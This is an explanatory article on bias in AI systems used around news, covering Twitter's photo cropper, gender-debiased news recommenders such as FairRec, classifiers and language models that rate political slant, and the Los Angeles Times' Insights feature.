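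Twitter's software kept the White woman in 82% of these images, compared with 57% in the company's own study. Dark backgrounds can't explain that preference, since the strip between the faces was white. But in an informal test of 92 trials that Prabhu ran in 2020, using faces from the same collection on a plain white background, the same software chose Black faces more often. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing an image's proportions, lighting or background could drastically change the results, which would make it easy for testers to get whatever result they wanted. The tests show that Twitter's cropper could treat racial groups differently, but there is no single figure for how biased it was.

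The choice of photos mattered just as much in tests of another complaint, that the cropper focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues found that at most three in 100 photos of each gender were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues tested 336 red-carpet photos of women in front of company logos, the kind of picture that had prompted complaints, and 138 of the crops (41%) focused on the body. The logos often drew the crop away from the face. The test included no photos of men, so it can't show whether they fared better.

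### Why Twitter gave up automatic cropping

In March 2021, Twitter began testing a display that showed photos of standard proportions in full, and it released this to everyone in May. Users could also preview how a photo would look before posting it. The company published its code and held a competition for outsiders to find other biases in the cropper.

Twitter concluded in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that cropping was "a decision best made by people". It explained that even a model adjusted to choose each group equally often would not let people decide how to present themselves.

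Yee and colleagues also point out that whom a crop harms depends on context. Suppose a photo of a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person is cropped to show only one of them. If they are software engineers, the person left out loses recognition, but if they are criminals, the person left in gets unwanted attention. News sites often need to make this distinction. Checking that software keeps people of each race in the frame equally often would not show whether it keeps Black people in mostly for crime stories.

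### Newer image models

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for such associations in a collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. They used software to label the apparent race and gender of the people shown. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, people labelled Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share, and people labelled Black about one and a half times theirs. The share of people labelled White was 22% lower than usual.

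A picture search tool trained on this collection might therefore suggest more Black or Middle Eastern faces for a crime story, but the study doesn't establish that. How often a word appeared with images of women or men predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias in the image generator Stable Diffusion and in versions of CLIP, a model that matches text with pictures. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions accompanied images of non-White people.

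Public tests of the image tools that newsrooms use are hard to find. *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) reports the closest recent one, which tested 15 general models that handle both pictures and text on 1,343 pairs of news images and questions. The images came from outlets such as the BBC, Reuters and Fox News. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer for bias. For 14 of the 15 models, answers to questions about race had lower average bias scores than answers to questions about gender.

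Narayanan and colleagues combined the scores for all the questions about race and did not compare images of Black people with images of White people, so their results don't show whether the models treated racial groups equally. A model that stereotyped only Black people could get the same score as one that stereotyped everyone.

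## Gender stereotypes in personalised news recommendation

A news site whose recommender learns from clicks can recommend different stories to women and men without asking for their gender, because women and men differ on average in what they click.

### How clicks reveal gender

Many recent news recommenders represent each reader with a user embedding, a list of numbers like those used to represent words. The software turns every headline into an embedding, then combines the embeddings of the stories a reader has clicked to form the user embedding. It scores a new story by multiplying each number in the story's embedding by the matching number in the reader's and adding the results. Training adjusts the numbers so that stories readers clicked score higher than stories they saw but did not click.

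Suppose half of a site's readers are women, and that 60% of the women and 30% of the men read recipes, while 20% of the women and 5% of the men read fashion stories. Within each gender, assume recipe readers are no more likely than other readers to read fashion stories. Two-thirds of recipe readers are then women, so 15% of recipe readers read fashion stories, compared with about 10% of the other readers. A model trained on these clicks will rank fashion stories higher for anyone who reads recipes. In effect, it uses recipe reading as a proxy for gender, even though its data contain no gender labels.

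A man who reads recipes will also get more fashion stories, and a woman who doesn't read recipes will get fewer. On average, though, the same process gives women more fashion stories and men more sport.

### What the click datasets record

Few academic researchers have access to a news site's click records, so most rely on a handful of public datasets. The most widely used is Microsoft's MIND, which appears in 57% of the papers that built and tested news recommenders between 2022 and 2024, as van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*.

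| Dataset | Source | Users | What it records about readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, six weeks in 2019 | 1 million | Clicks and stories shown but not clicked; no gender, age or location |
| Adressa | Adresseavisen, a Norwegian newspaper, early 2017 | 3.1 million | Clicks, reading time, city and device; no gender or age |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, six weeks in 2023 | 1.1 million | Clicks, stories shown but not clicked, reading time and device; gender for about 7% of users and age group for about 3% |

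MIND and Adressa therefore can't show whether women and men get different recommendations. EB-NeRD can, but only for the few readers who gave their gender. Teams in a 2024 contest used it to predict clicks, and the organisers also had each team's software rank the same 250 new articles for 200,000 users. Of these users, 28,404 had identified as men and only 5,030 as women.

Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) report in *EB-NeRD* that sport made up about a quarter of the recommendations from the 32 most accurate competition entries. Sport's share was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and entertainment's was 2.6 points higher. Both gaps almost vanished when the organisers ranked the articles at random, so the selection of articles available to rank doesn't explain them.

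The gap between women and men depended heavily on the recommender's design. One method recommended 14.3 points less sport to women than to men, while another recommended slightly more. Kruse and colleagues ran each method only once, so the exact figures for single methods are uncertain. The software also may not have learned these gaps from clicks alone. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024), which describes the contest rules, states that teams could use readers' gender and age as inputs.

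### Two embeddings and an adversary

*FairRec* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to remove gender from news recommendations. It starts from NRMS, a standard recommender that builds a user embedding from the headlines a reader has clicked. It uses a month of records from 10,000 users, of whom 2,484 had given their gender as male and 1,744 as female.

FairRec gives each reader two embeddings. The first is meant to carry everything in the reader's clicks that relates to gender, and the second the reader's remaining interests. During training, the software adds the two to predict clicks. When it ranks stories, it uses only the second.

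Suppose a woman's gender embedding is (0, 0.6) and her gender-free embedding is (0.8, 0). A fashion story's embedding is (0.5, 0.7) and a sports story's is (0.5, −0.7).

| Story | Score in training, using both embeddings | Score for ranking, using the gender-free embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 0.40 + 0.42 = 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Sport | 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02 | 0.40 |

The gender embedding accounts for the whole gap between the stories, so removing it makes the stories equal. The model still has to be trained with it because gender helps predict clicks. If the model had to predict clicks from the other embedding alone, training would push gender information back into that embedding.

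Three further steps keep the two embeddings apart:

1. A small classifier predicts the reader's gender from the gender embedding, and training rewards it for being right. This draws information about gender into that embedding.
2. An adversary, a second classifier, tries to guess gender from the gender-free embedding. The adversary learns to guess better while the recommender learns to make it fail.
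3. An orthogonality penalty rises as the two embeddings become more similar. It equals the absolute value of the cosine between them, which is zero in the example above.

The recommender's training then tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = click errors + 0.5 × gender classifier's errors + 0.5 × orthogonality penalty − 0.5 × adversary's errors

The minus sign rewards the recommender when the adversary guesses wrongly. For the 5,772 users who hadn't given their gender, Wu and colleagues switched off both gender classifiers.

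The orthogonality penalty is there because fooling one adversary doesn't prove that the information is gone. Gonen and Goldberg found a similar problem in debiased word embeddings.

### Guessing gender from the recommendations

To measure fairness, Wu and colleagues trained another classifier to predict readers' gender from the top stories recommended to them. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

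| Method | Gender guessed correctly from the top story | From the top ten stories |
|---|---|---|
| NRMS, the standard recommender | 63.1% | 70.1% |
| Adversary with a single embedding | 58.9% | 66.7% |
| FairRec | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Random order | 50.1% | 50.0% |

FairRec was slightly less accurate than the standard recommender. AUC, which here is the probability that a clicked story ranks above one the reader saw but didn't click, fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. Random ranking scores 50%, so FairRec lost about 7% of the standard recommender's advantage over chance. These figures are averages over all test sessions, so the loss could be larger for some readers.

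Random ranking gets the best possible fairness score, so the score means little without a measure of accuracy. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure because it is based on clicks on stories shown by an earlier recommender. If that recommender showed women more fashion stories, a fairer one would seem less accurate partly because its recommendations were different.

Wu and colleagues also describe two readers picked at random. The woman had clicked stories about a former baseball player with brain cancer, the Oscars and Miss Universe. NRMS gave a story about an American football coach a score of 0.24 for her, while FairRec gave it 0.81. The researchers present the higher score as a better match for her interest in sport. But someone who opens a story about a sportsman's cancer may not want to read about coaching vacancies, so the higher score could also be an overcorrection.

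FairRec worked less well on recommenders that compare each new story with the stories a reader has clicked, without first summarising the reader in one fixed embedding. *FairRank* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is designed for these models. It compares a reader's history with a story the site displayed and with a random story, because the site's choice of stories to display may already be biased. An adversary model then predicts the reader's gender from each comparison, and a penalty keeps the two predictions similar. On one such recommender, FairRec reduced correct gender predictions from 58.3% to 55.7%, and FairRank reduced them to 53.1%. FairRank's AUC was half a point below the original model's.

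These percentages can't be compared with those in the table above. The FairRank study used the same 10,000 users as the FairRec study and also tested NRMS, but the classifier guessed gender correctly from NRMS's top ten only 56.7% of the time, compared with 70.1% in the FairRec study. This is probably mainly because the FairRank study picked the ten from 100 random stories, while the FairRec study picked them from all 42,255. A small random pool offers fewer stereotyped choices. Real feeds usually draw on a large pool, so the newer FairRank test may understate the problem.

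Both studies come from largely the same research group, and independent replications that use real readers' gender are hard to find. Later work on the general problem often uses data from outside news. *Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025), for example, tested gender on film data.

### Fairness to readers and fairness to publishers

A recommender can also be unfair to the organisations whose stories it ranks. Fairness to readers doesn't guarantee fairness to publishers, or vice versa. Suppose a recommender shows everyone the same ten stories from one large newspaper. Nobody could guess a reader's gender from the list, but other publishers get no exposure. Now suppose a fashion site gets half the exposure, entirely from women, and a sports site gets the other half, entirely from men. The publishers have equal exposure, but each reader's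 gender is obvious from the stories they are shown.

*ProFairRec* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies FairRec's method to publishers. It splits the embeddings of stories and readers into a part that carries information about publishers and a part that should not, and ranks stories using only the second part. The researchers tested it on MIND after collecting the names of 1,705 publishers from the MSN website. They divided the publishers in half by average clicks per story, then compared how often the recommender put a story from each half in readers' top ten.

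With NRMS, a story from the less popular half was 0.12 times as likely to be recommended as one from the more popular half. With ProFairRec, the ratio rose to 0.36, where 1 would mean equally likely, and AUC fell from 68.1% to 67.6%.

Equal exposure is a debatable goal here. Some publishers get few clicks because larger rivals crowd them out, and others get few because their stories are poor. Comparing large groups of publishers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The measure also counts exposure per story, so a publisher could double its exposure by publishing twice as many stories of the same kind.

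### A small lead can grow

Because recommenders learn partly from their own past output, an early difference in exposure can reinforce itself. Suppose women like fashion and sport equally, but fashion happens to get 55% of the exposure in their feeds and sport 45%. Because they like both equally, fashion also gets 55% of their clicks.

If the recommender gives each topic exposure in proportion to its past clicks, fashion stays at 55%. The accident never corrects itself, but it doesn't get worse. If exposure is instead proportional to the square of past clicks, the new share is

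0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.3025 / 0.505 ≈ 0.60

Repeating the calculation gives 69% and then 83%. If men's feeds had started with 45% fashion, the same rule would have reduced that share to 17% after three rounds. The click records would then suggest a large difference in taste between women and men, even though both groups like the two topics equally.

Exposure can grow faster than clicks because rankings put the highest-scoring stories first and readers look mostly at the top. A slightly higher score therefore brings much more attention, as it did in Twitter's photo cropper.

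The toy model leaves out most of what happens on a real site. News stories expire within days, and a World Cup final can change what everyone clicks. Readers get bored, editors choose some stories, and people arrive through searches and notifications. With few clicks, chance would also change the shares, even under the proportional rule.

Some of these forces slow the loop without stopping it. If editors kept a fifth of the space and divided it equally between the topics, fashion's share would rise from 55% to 58%, then 62%, then 69%, and eventually settle near 89%. Editors would have to control at least half of the space to bring the topics back towards equal shares.

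Researchers would need to follow the same readers over time to find evidence of such a loop on a real news site. Kruse and colleagues point out that their contest couldn't show one, because each reader got a single ranking of a fixed set of stories.

### Should recommendations depend on gender?

FairRec's goal is that nobody should be able to tell a reader's gender from the recommendations. The case for it can be set out in four premises:

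1. Recommendations affect what people learn about, so a group that sees less of a subject may lose something.
2. A news site therefore needs a good reason to show women and men different subjects.
3. The only reason a recommender has is that women and men have clicked different stories in the past.
4. That is not a good enough reason.

A weaker goal would be to give two readers with identical histories the same recommendations. A recommender that receives only clicks already does this, since it has no separate information about gender. Some people would still object because, as in the recipe example, the average woman gets more fashion stories than her own clicks on fashion justify.

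Critics usually object to the fourth premise because some differences in clicks reflect real preferences. A woman who enjoys fashion stories gains nothing if the site hides them to make her list look like a man's. Respecting readers' choices is a good reason to personalise a feed.

Defenders of FairRec's goal can reply that clicks also reflect where a site placed its stories. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app that let readers state their interests. Headline sections accounted for 65.4% of the clicks. When a personalised list existed for the same day, it contained only 11.3% of the stories readers clicked, slightly more than the 9.1% expected by chance. Much of what people read therefore seems to depend on the page's layout, though headline sections may also attract clicks because they carry the day's most interesting stories.

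Data from the same app partly support the objection. The topic a reader clicked most was among that reader's stated interests 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% when Park assigned interests by chance. Clicks evidently reflect some real preference. Park didn't compare women and men, so the study can't show how much of a gender gap comes from placement.

FairRec's small loss of accuracy slightly weakens the objection. If gender-related clicks were essential to knowing what readers want, removing them should have reduced accuracy more.

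The first premise is strong for some subjects and weak for others, because a reader who misses election news loses more than one who misses a fashion story. In the Danish contest, the average gap in the general news category was only 0.9 points, in women's favour. Most of the difference was in sport and entertainment, where it is harder to argue that readers need identical lists.

To test how much of its gender gap in clicks comes from placement, a site could randomly assign stories to a few prominent positions and compare women's and men's clicks on them. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of preference, though years of earlier feeds may have shaped that preference too.

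### Language models as recommenders

A language model can pick up stereotypes from its general training text and bring them to its recommendations, even if it has never seen the site's click records. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) gave three small open models the reading histories of 300 MIND users and asked the models to suggest five news headlines. In a paired-input test, the researchers replaced "this user" with "him", "her" or "them" and measured how much the suggestions changed.

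They then told the models to consider possible biases and be fair to every group. For each pronoun, they had measured how much the suggested headlines overlapped with those for "this user". The instruction reduced the gap in overlap between the most and least affected pronouns from 0.22 to 0.13 for Google's Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.07 for Meta's Llama, but made no difference for Mistral, which had started at 0.04. Llama's suggestions also matched what users had clicked less closely, with the score falling from 0.61 to 0.46. FairRec lost much less accuracy, though the two studies measure accuracy differently.

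A more specific instruction, to avoid bias "with regards to" gender, sometimes backfired by drawing attention to gender. When the prompt contained "her", the models suggested more stories about women's achievements and women's sport, while suggestions for "him" and "them" hardly changed.

Language models don't always follow the stereotype of fashion for women and sport for men. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, had versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 rank MIND stories for users with typically male or female names. Users with male names got more political news, and those with female names got more news about life, health, art and sport. On YouTube, whose recommender works differently, *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) found that profiles designed to look female got more political content than those designed to look male.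 A newsroom can't predict the direction of a bias from the stereotype, so it has to test its own system.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which the user always clicked the top story and the model then ranked the news again. Over several rounds, the model gradually recommended more art and education news for male names than for female names. A reader who always clicks the top story is an extreme case, so the simulation probably exaggerates the speed of the change. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026.

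### The missing data on race

No study has yet done for race what FairRec did for gender, because none of the three main public datasets records readers' race. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek point out that researchers can't use these datasets to check how well a recommender serves minority groups. EB-NeRD's postcodes could help researchers estimate readers' income or social background, but they would be a poor substitute for race.

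The closest evidence on race also comes from names. Xu and colleagues found that the models recommended more political news and less art news to users with typically Black names. The study attached invented names to real reading histories, so the result shows how the models responded to a name, not what Black readers see on news sites. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023), an earlier test, included race but covered films and music.

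Researchers know more about racial disparities in whose writing gets recommended. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), three language models chose from 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their race in a survey. The models saw only the text, yet Black authors' share of the chosen posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. After the researchers accounted for topic, length and tone, the gap remained statistically significant for only one model, Anthropic's Claude, so much of it seems to come from the kinds of post the models preferred. These figures for Twitter posts may not apply to journalists' articles.

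FairRec's method would work with race labels as well as gender labels, but a small minority would give the adversary few examples to learn from. Researchers lack click records from readers who have stated their race, along with every story the site showed them and its position on the page, over months rather than weeks. Collecting these data for all readers would create a serious privacy risk, especially for marginalised groups. A news site could instead recruit a panel of volunteers, as surveys do, and include enough people from each minority to compare their feeds.

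## Classifiers that rate the political slant of news

Researchers have almost no data on news readers' race, but they have political labels for many news outlets. Some websites use these labels to balance what they show. AllSides, an American company, puts left, centre and right coverage of the same event side by side, and Ground News points out stories that outlets on one side have mostly ignored. Labelling every article by hand is slow and expensive, so developers train classifiers on existing labels to rate articles automatically.

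### Where the labels come from

Most of these labels start as outlet ratings, which give a whole news organisation a single score or a left, centre or right label. AllSides combines staff reviews, outside research, public feedback and surveys in which people judge articles without knowing the outlet. Hiding the outlet stops people from judging the brand, but a small team still decides the final label by consensus. Ad Fontes Media averages the scores that analysts from the left, centre and right give to sample articles, so its ratings depend on who the analysts are and which articles they read.

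Reviewers at Media Bias/Fact Check place each outlet on a seven-point scale from left to right and rate its factual reporting separately. Researchers often use the site because it covers many extreme and unreliable outlets. But its idea of left and right comes from American political disputes. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) turned the site's method into questions for language models, using 16 policy areas that included gun rights and voter identification.

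A single rating for an outlet also applies to its court reports, opinion columns and recipes. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, ran a filter for political content on a news dataset whose articles had inherited their outlets' labels of left, centre or right. The filter classified about two-thirds of the articles as non-political, and when the researchers looked at examples, they mostly agreed.

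AllSides also labels individual articles. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 of them from 73 outlets and found that only 1,080, or 3.1%, had a different label from their outlet. This may be because an outlet's rating is a good guide to its articles, or because reviewers who know where an article appeared rarely depart from the outlet's rating. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), which used the same articles to test GPT models, treats publishers' labels as conventions rather than objective truth.

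Crowd workers are a cheaper source of labels. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes MBIC, a set of 1,700 sentences from eight American outlets. Ten workers judged whether each sentence's wording was biased or opinionated, while the outlets' left, centre and right categories came from AllSides and Ad Fontes. Baly and colleagues consider crowd labels risky because many people are poor at noticing media bias.

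All these categories fit news from outside the United States poorly. *NewsLens* (2026), a test of software that compares coverage of the same event, labels The Hindu left of centre and Republic World conservative in their coverage of Kashmir, where the main dispute is between India and Pakistan. It also labels RT conservative. The Russian state funds RT, which probably matters more to its coverage of the war in Ukraine than any position on an American scale.

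### Recognising the outlet instead of the slant

If 97% of articles have the same label as their outlet, a classifier that only recognised outlets would be 97% accurate. Suppose the right-leaning Gazette writes "per cent" and the left-leaning Courier writes "%". A classifier trained on both papers could treat the percent sign as evidence of left-wing views and do well on new articles from these papers without learning anything about politics.

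Baly and colleagues tested for this shortcut by comparing models trained with and without other articles from the outlets in the test set. The test set contained 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. The researchers removed the names of authors and outlets from the text, then trained an LSTM (an older neural network that reads words in order) and BERT (a Google language model from 2018).

| Accuracy on the same 1,200 articles | LSTM | BERT |
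|---|---|---|
| Training included the 12 outlets | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Training excluded the 12 outlets | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Giving every article the commonest label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

The difficulty of the articles can't explain the fall, because both versions used the same test set. In a separate experiment, BERT identified which of the 73 outlets had published an article 80.1% of the time, so the text still contained plenty of clues to its source after the names were removed. The exact size of the fall is less certain, because 12 outlets are a small sample and the researchers trained each model only once.

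Accuracy makes BERT look worse than a program that never reads the article, which is slightly unfair. Researchers often use the F1 score instead. For each label, it combines precision (the share of articles given the label that deserve it) with recall (the share of articles deserving the label that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that gives every article the most common label has a precision of 0.417 and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 for that label is 0.59. Its F1 for the other two labels is zero, so its average F1 is 0.20. BERT's average F1 on the unfamiliar outlets was 0.36, still close to that of random guessing.

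Baly and colleagues tried two ways to block the shortcut. One used an adversary, like the one in FairRec, that tried to guess the outlet instead of the reader's gender. This raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 46.2%. The other trained the model on sets of three articles about the same topic: an anchor, an article with the same slant from a different outlet, and an article with a different slant from the anchor's own outlet. Training adjusts the articles' embeddings to reduce

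loss = max(distance to same slant − distance to same outlet + margin, 0)

Suppose the article with the same slant is at a distance of 5 from the anchor, the article from the same outlet is at a distance of 2, and the margin is 1. The loss is then 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. It reaches zero only when the article with the same slant is closer to the anchor than the other article by at least 1.

That method reached 51.4%. It had little data to draw on, because two articles from the same outlet can have different labels only if at least one label differs from the outlet's own rating. The whole collection had only 1,080 articles with such a label, so the 35,017 sets must have reused each one more than 30 times on average.

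The best result, 72.0%, came from also giving the model a summary of the Twitter profiles of up to 1,000 of each outlet's followers. The profiles alone gave 62.7%. This summary is the same for every article from an outlet, so much of the improvement came from using followers to estimate the outlet's rating. That helps with rating a new outlet, but is much less useful to an editor who wants to know whether one article departs from the paper's usual line.

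### Newer classifiers

Volf and Simko combined 12 English-language datasets about American politics. Using the ten that didn't overlap heavily, they repeatedly trained models on nine and tested them on the tenth. Their version of POLITICS, a model with extra training on political news, had an average F1 of 85 on the kinds of text it had trained on and 64 on the dataset left out. A larger model, DeBERTa, scored 75 and 66. These averages include datasets with no centre label, where random guessing is right half the time. On the four left-out news datasets with a centre label, POLITICS scored between 43 and 63.

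The score of 63 was for Baly's articles, but it doesn't show that the outlet problem has shrunk, because Volf and Simko held out datasets rather than outlets, and the same newspaper can appear in several datasets. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether their models had learned outlets' styles.

General language models can rate slant without being trained on labelled articles, but their ratings depend on what they already associate with left and right. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared models' ratings with AllSides' labels on 9,830 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 50 and Meta's Llama 3.3 had 55. Further training on labelled articles raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 to 72, though some of that gain could again come from recognising outlets.

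Chatterjee also estimated how much an article's tone towards a subject affected its label, counting left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. Moving from a fairly negative to a fairly positive tone about Donald Trump shifted the human label to the right by about 0.14, though the true effect could be zero. The shift was 0.32 for Llama and 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, falling to 0.16 after GPT-4o-mini had further training. Llama also scored the tone of every article, which may have exaggerated the link with its own labels. Still, a model without further training will probably place a friendly report about Trump further right than AllSides' reviewers would.

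An article's subject alone can have a similar effect. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), an early paper on the labelling project of the same name, reports that its language model associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. The researchers put more trust in differences between articles about the same event, since the subject can't explain those.

### Partisan training text and what a filter catches

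A model's political associations can also affect tasks unrelated to rating slant. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) showed this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by giving RoBERTa and GPT-2, two language models from 2019, further training on six collections of text. Three came from left, centre and right news outlets, and three from left-wing, non-political and right-wing Reddit forums. The researchers wanted to know whether text that isn't openly hateful can still make a model unfair, and they filtered out potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models.

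The researchers measured the models' politics with the political compass test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The answers give an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 generated a reply to each statement, and another model classified whether the reply agreed with it.

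The models generally moved left after training on left-wing text and right after training on right-wing text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for news text. Text from after Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually moved models further from the centre than earlier text did. Adding more partisan text and training for longer did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

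Critics of the political compass test complain of vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian slant, so its scores are weak evidence. In an experiment more relevant to a newsroom, Feng and colleagues then took the original RoBERTa and four versions that had been further trained on partisan text, and trained all five on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. Only the earlier partisan text differed, so it is the likely cause of any consistent difference in the results.

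Overall, the versions were almost equally good at detecting hate speech. The table shows their scores, out of 100, by the group attacked.

| Further training on | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
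| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-trained versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right-trained versions did better for dominant groups such as men and White people, but this is less clear because the version trained on right-wing Reddit had the lowest score for men. Most of the gaps are one or two points, and every version scored higher for Black people than for White people.

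When detecting misinformation, the left-trained versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while the right-trained versions did the opposite. For example, both left-trained versions flagged a false claim by Trump about crime but accepted a claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices that the dataset labelled false. Both right-trained versions flagged Sanders's claim but accepted Trump's.

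Some scores for single outlets may be based on very few articles. The version trained on left-wing news scored 96.30% on National Review and 82.35% on the Washington Times, which match 26 correct answers out of 27 and 14 out of 17. If the samples were that small, one more mistake would lower the National Review score by about four points and the Washington Times score by about six.

Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single version. Feng and colleagues credit the mix of perspectives, but combining several models often improves accuracy even when they have no political differences. A fairer comparison would be with a group of models all trained on text from one side.

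*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) matched the sources of three large training collections to a list of 94 news outlets. In RefinedWeb, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents and right-leaning ones 0.22%, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio was roughly five to one in the other two collections. Part of the imbalance comes from which outlets the researchers could match, since the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. For RefinedWeb, the average left-leaning outlet on the list supplied about 1.6 times as many documents as the average right-leaning one. Document counts can't establish what mix would be neutral or how much the documents changed a model's behaviour.

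### Language models as raters of outlets

A language model can rate outlets itself instead of learning from existing ratings. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) gave GPT-4 only outlets' web addresses and compared its political labels with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. In 2025, Yang and Menczer compared models' credibility ratings of news sources with experts' ratings. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, a company that scores outlets' reliability.

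Because agreement with experts doesn't show whether the public would accept the ratings, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, added surveys that reported each political camp's views separately. They asked three open models, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, to rate the slant and credibility of 27 American and 20 German outlets. The 22,560 prompts included English and German versions, two wordings and ten repetitions of each.

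The table shows how closely the models' rankings of American outlets matched people's. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Compared with | Political slant | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | −0.05 to 0.14 |
| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | −0.24 to −0.01 |

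Americans of all political camps largely agree with the models on which outlets lean left or right. They disagree about which outlets to trust, and the models' trust ratings are closer to those of Democrats. This could reflect a left-wing bias in the models, but Media Bias/Fact Check's own credibility ratings also correlate with Democrats' trust (0.72), so a model that copied the site would seem to favour Democrats too. The site's correlation with Republicans' trust is −0.47, which isn't statistically significant with so few outlets. Some of the gap may also arise because the comparison with experts was about factual reporting, while the comparison with the public was about trustworthiness.

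The models may have memorised the experts' ratings and copied them. GPT-OSS mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in a handful. Mixtral never did, but a model can use a memorised rating without naming its source. If the models copied the ratings, their agreement with the experts is not evidence that either is right.

The language of the prompt made little difference to the ratings, although GPT-OSS failed to give a usable answer more often in German. Its slant ratings of German outlets correlated at 0.97 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, and nearly as closely with the German public's views. A correlation of rankings tests only the order of the outlets, so it can't show whether the site's American scale places the centre correctly for Germany. If the site placed every German newspaper one step too far to the left, the correlation would be the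 same. A misplaced centre is the most likely result of applying American categories to a country with several large parties.

### The Los Angeles Times labels its opinion pages

On March 3, 2025, Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, introduced Insights, an AI feature for opinion columns, editorials and commentary. According to the newspaper, Insights identifies where an article's views may fall on the political spectrum, summarises its ideas and presents different views from other sources. The newspaper's editorial staff do not create the analysis. In its explanation of the feature, the newspaper does not name a rating body or panel whose judgements the labels should match, so readers who disagree with a label have no stated standard to check it against.

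The feature drew criticism within a day for its counterarguments rather than its political labels. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about the 100th anniversary of Anaheim, California, removing Ku Klux Klan members from its city council. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* quotes the note that Insights added to the column. It said local histories sometimes presented the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

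Many readers took this as a defence of the Klan, but Arellano disagreed. In a follow-up column, quoted in TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, he put the last four words in italics and pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of the text. With those words included, the sentence can be read as criticising the local histories for playing down the threat. Arellano said the AI "actually got that right", according to WebJosh's *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*.

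The placement was harder to defend. The Decoder reports that the sentence appeared under the heading "Different Views on the Topic", which made a description of how people had excused the Klan look like a reply to Arellano. A feature that must find another side to every column will sometimes produce one the paper wouldn't want to publish. An editor could have noticed this before publication.

The paper removed Insights from Arellano's column a few hours after a New York Times reporter drew attention to the text, but kept it on other opinion pieces. Soon-Shiong called the incident "a good lesson" that AI was "not fully there yet". According to a headline in TheWrap, the paper later moved on from the bias meter.

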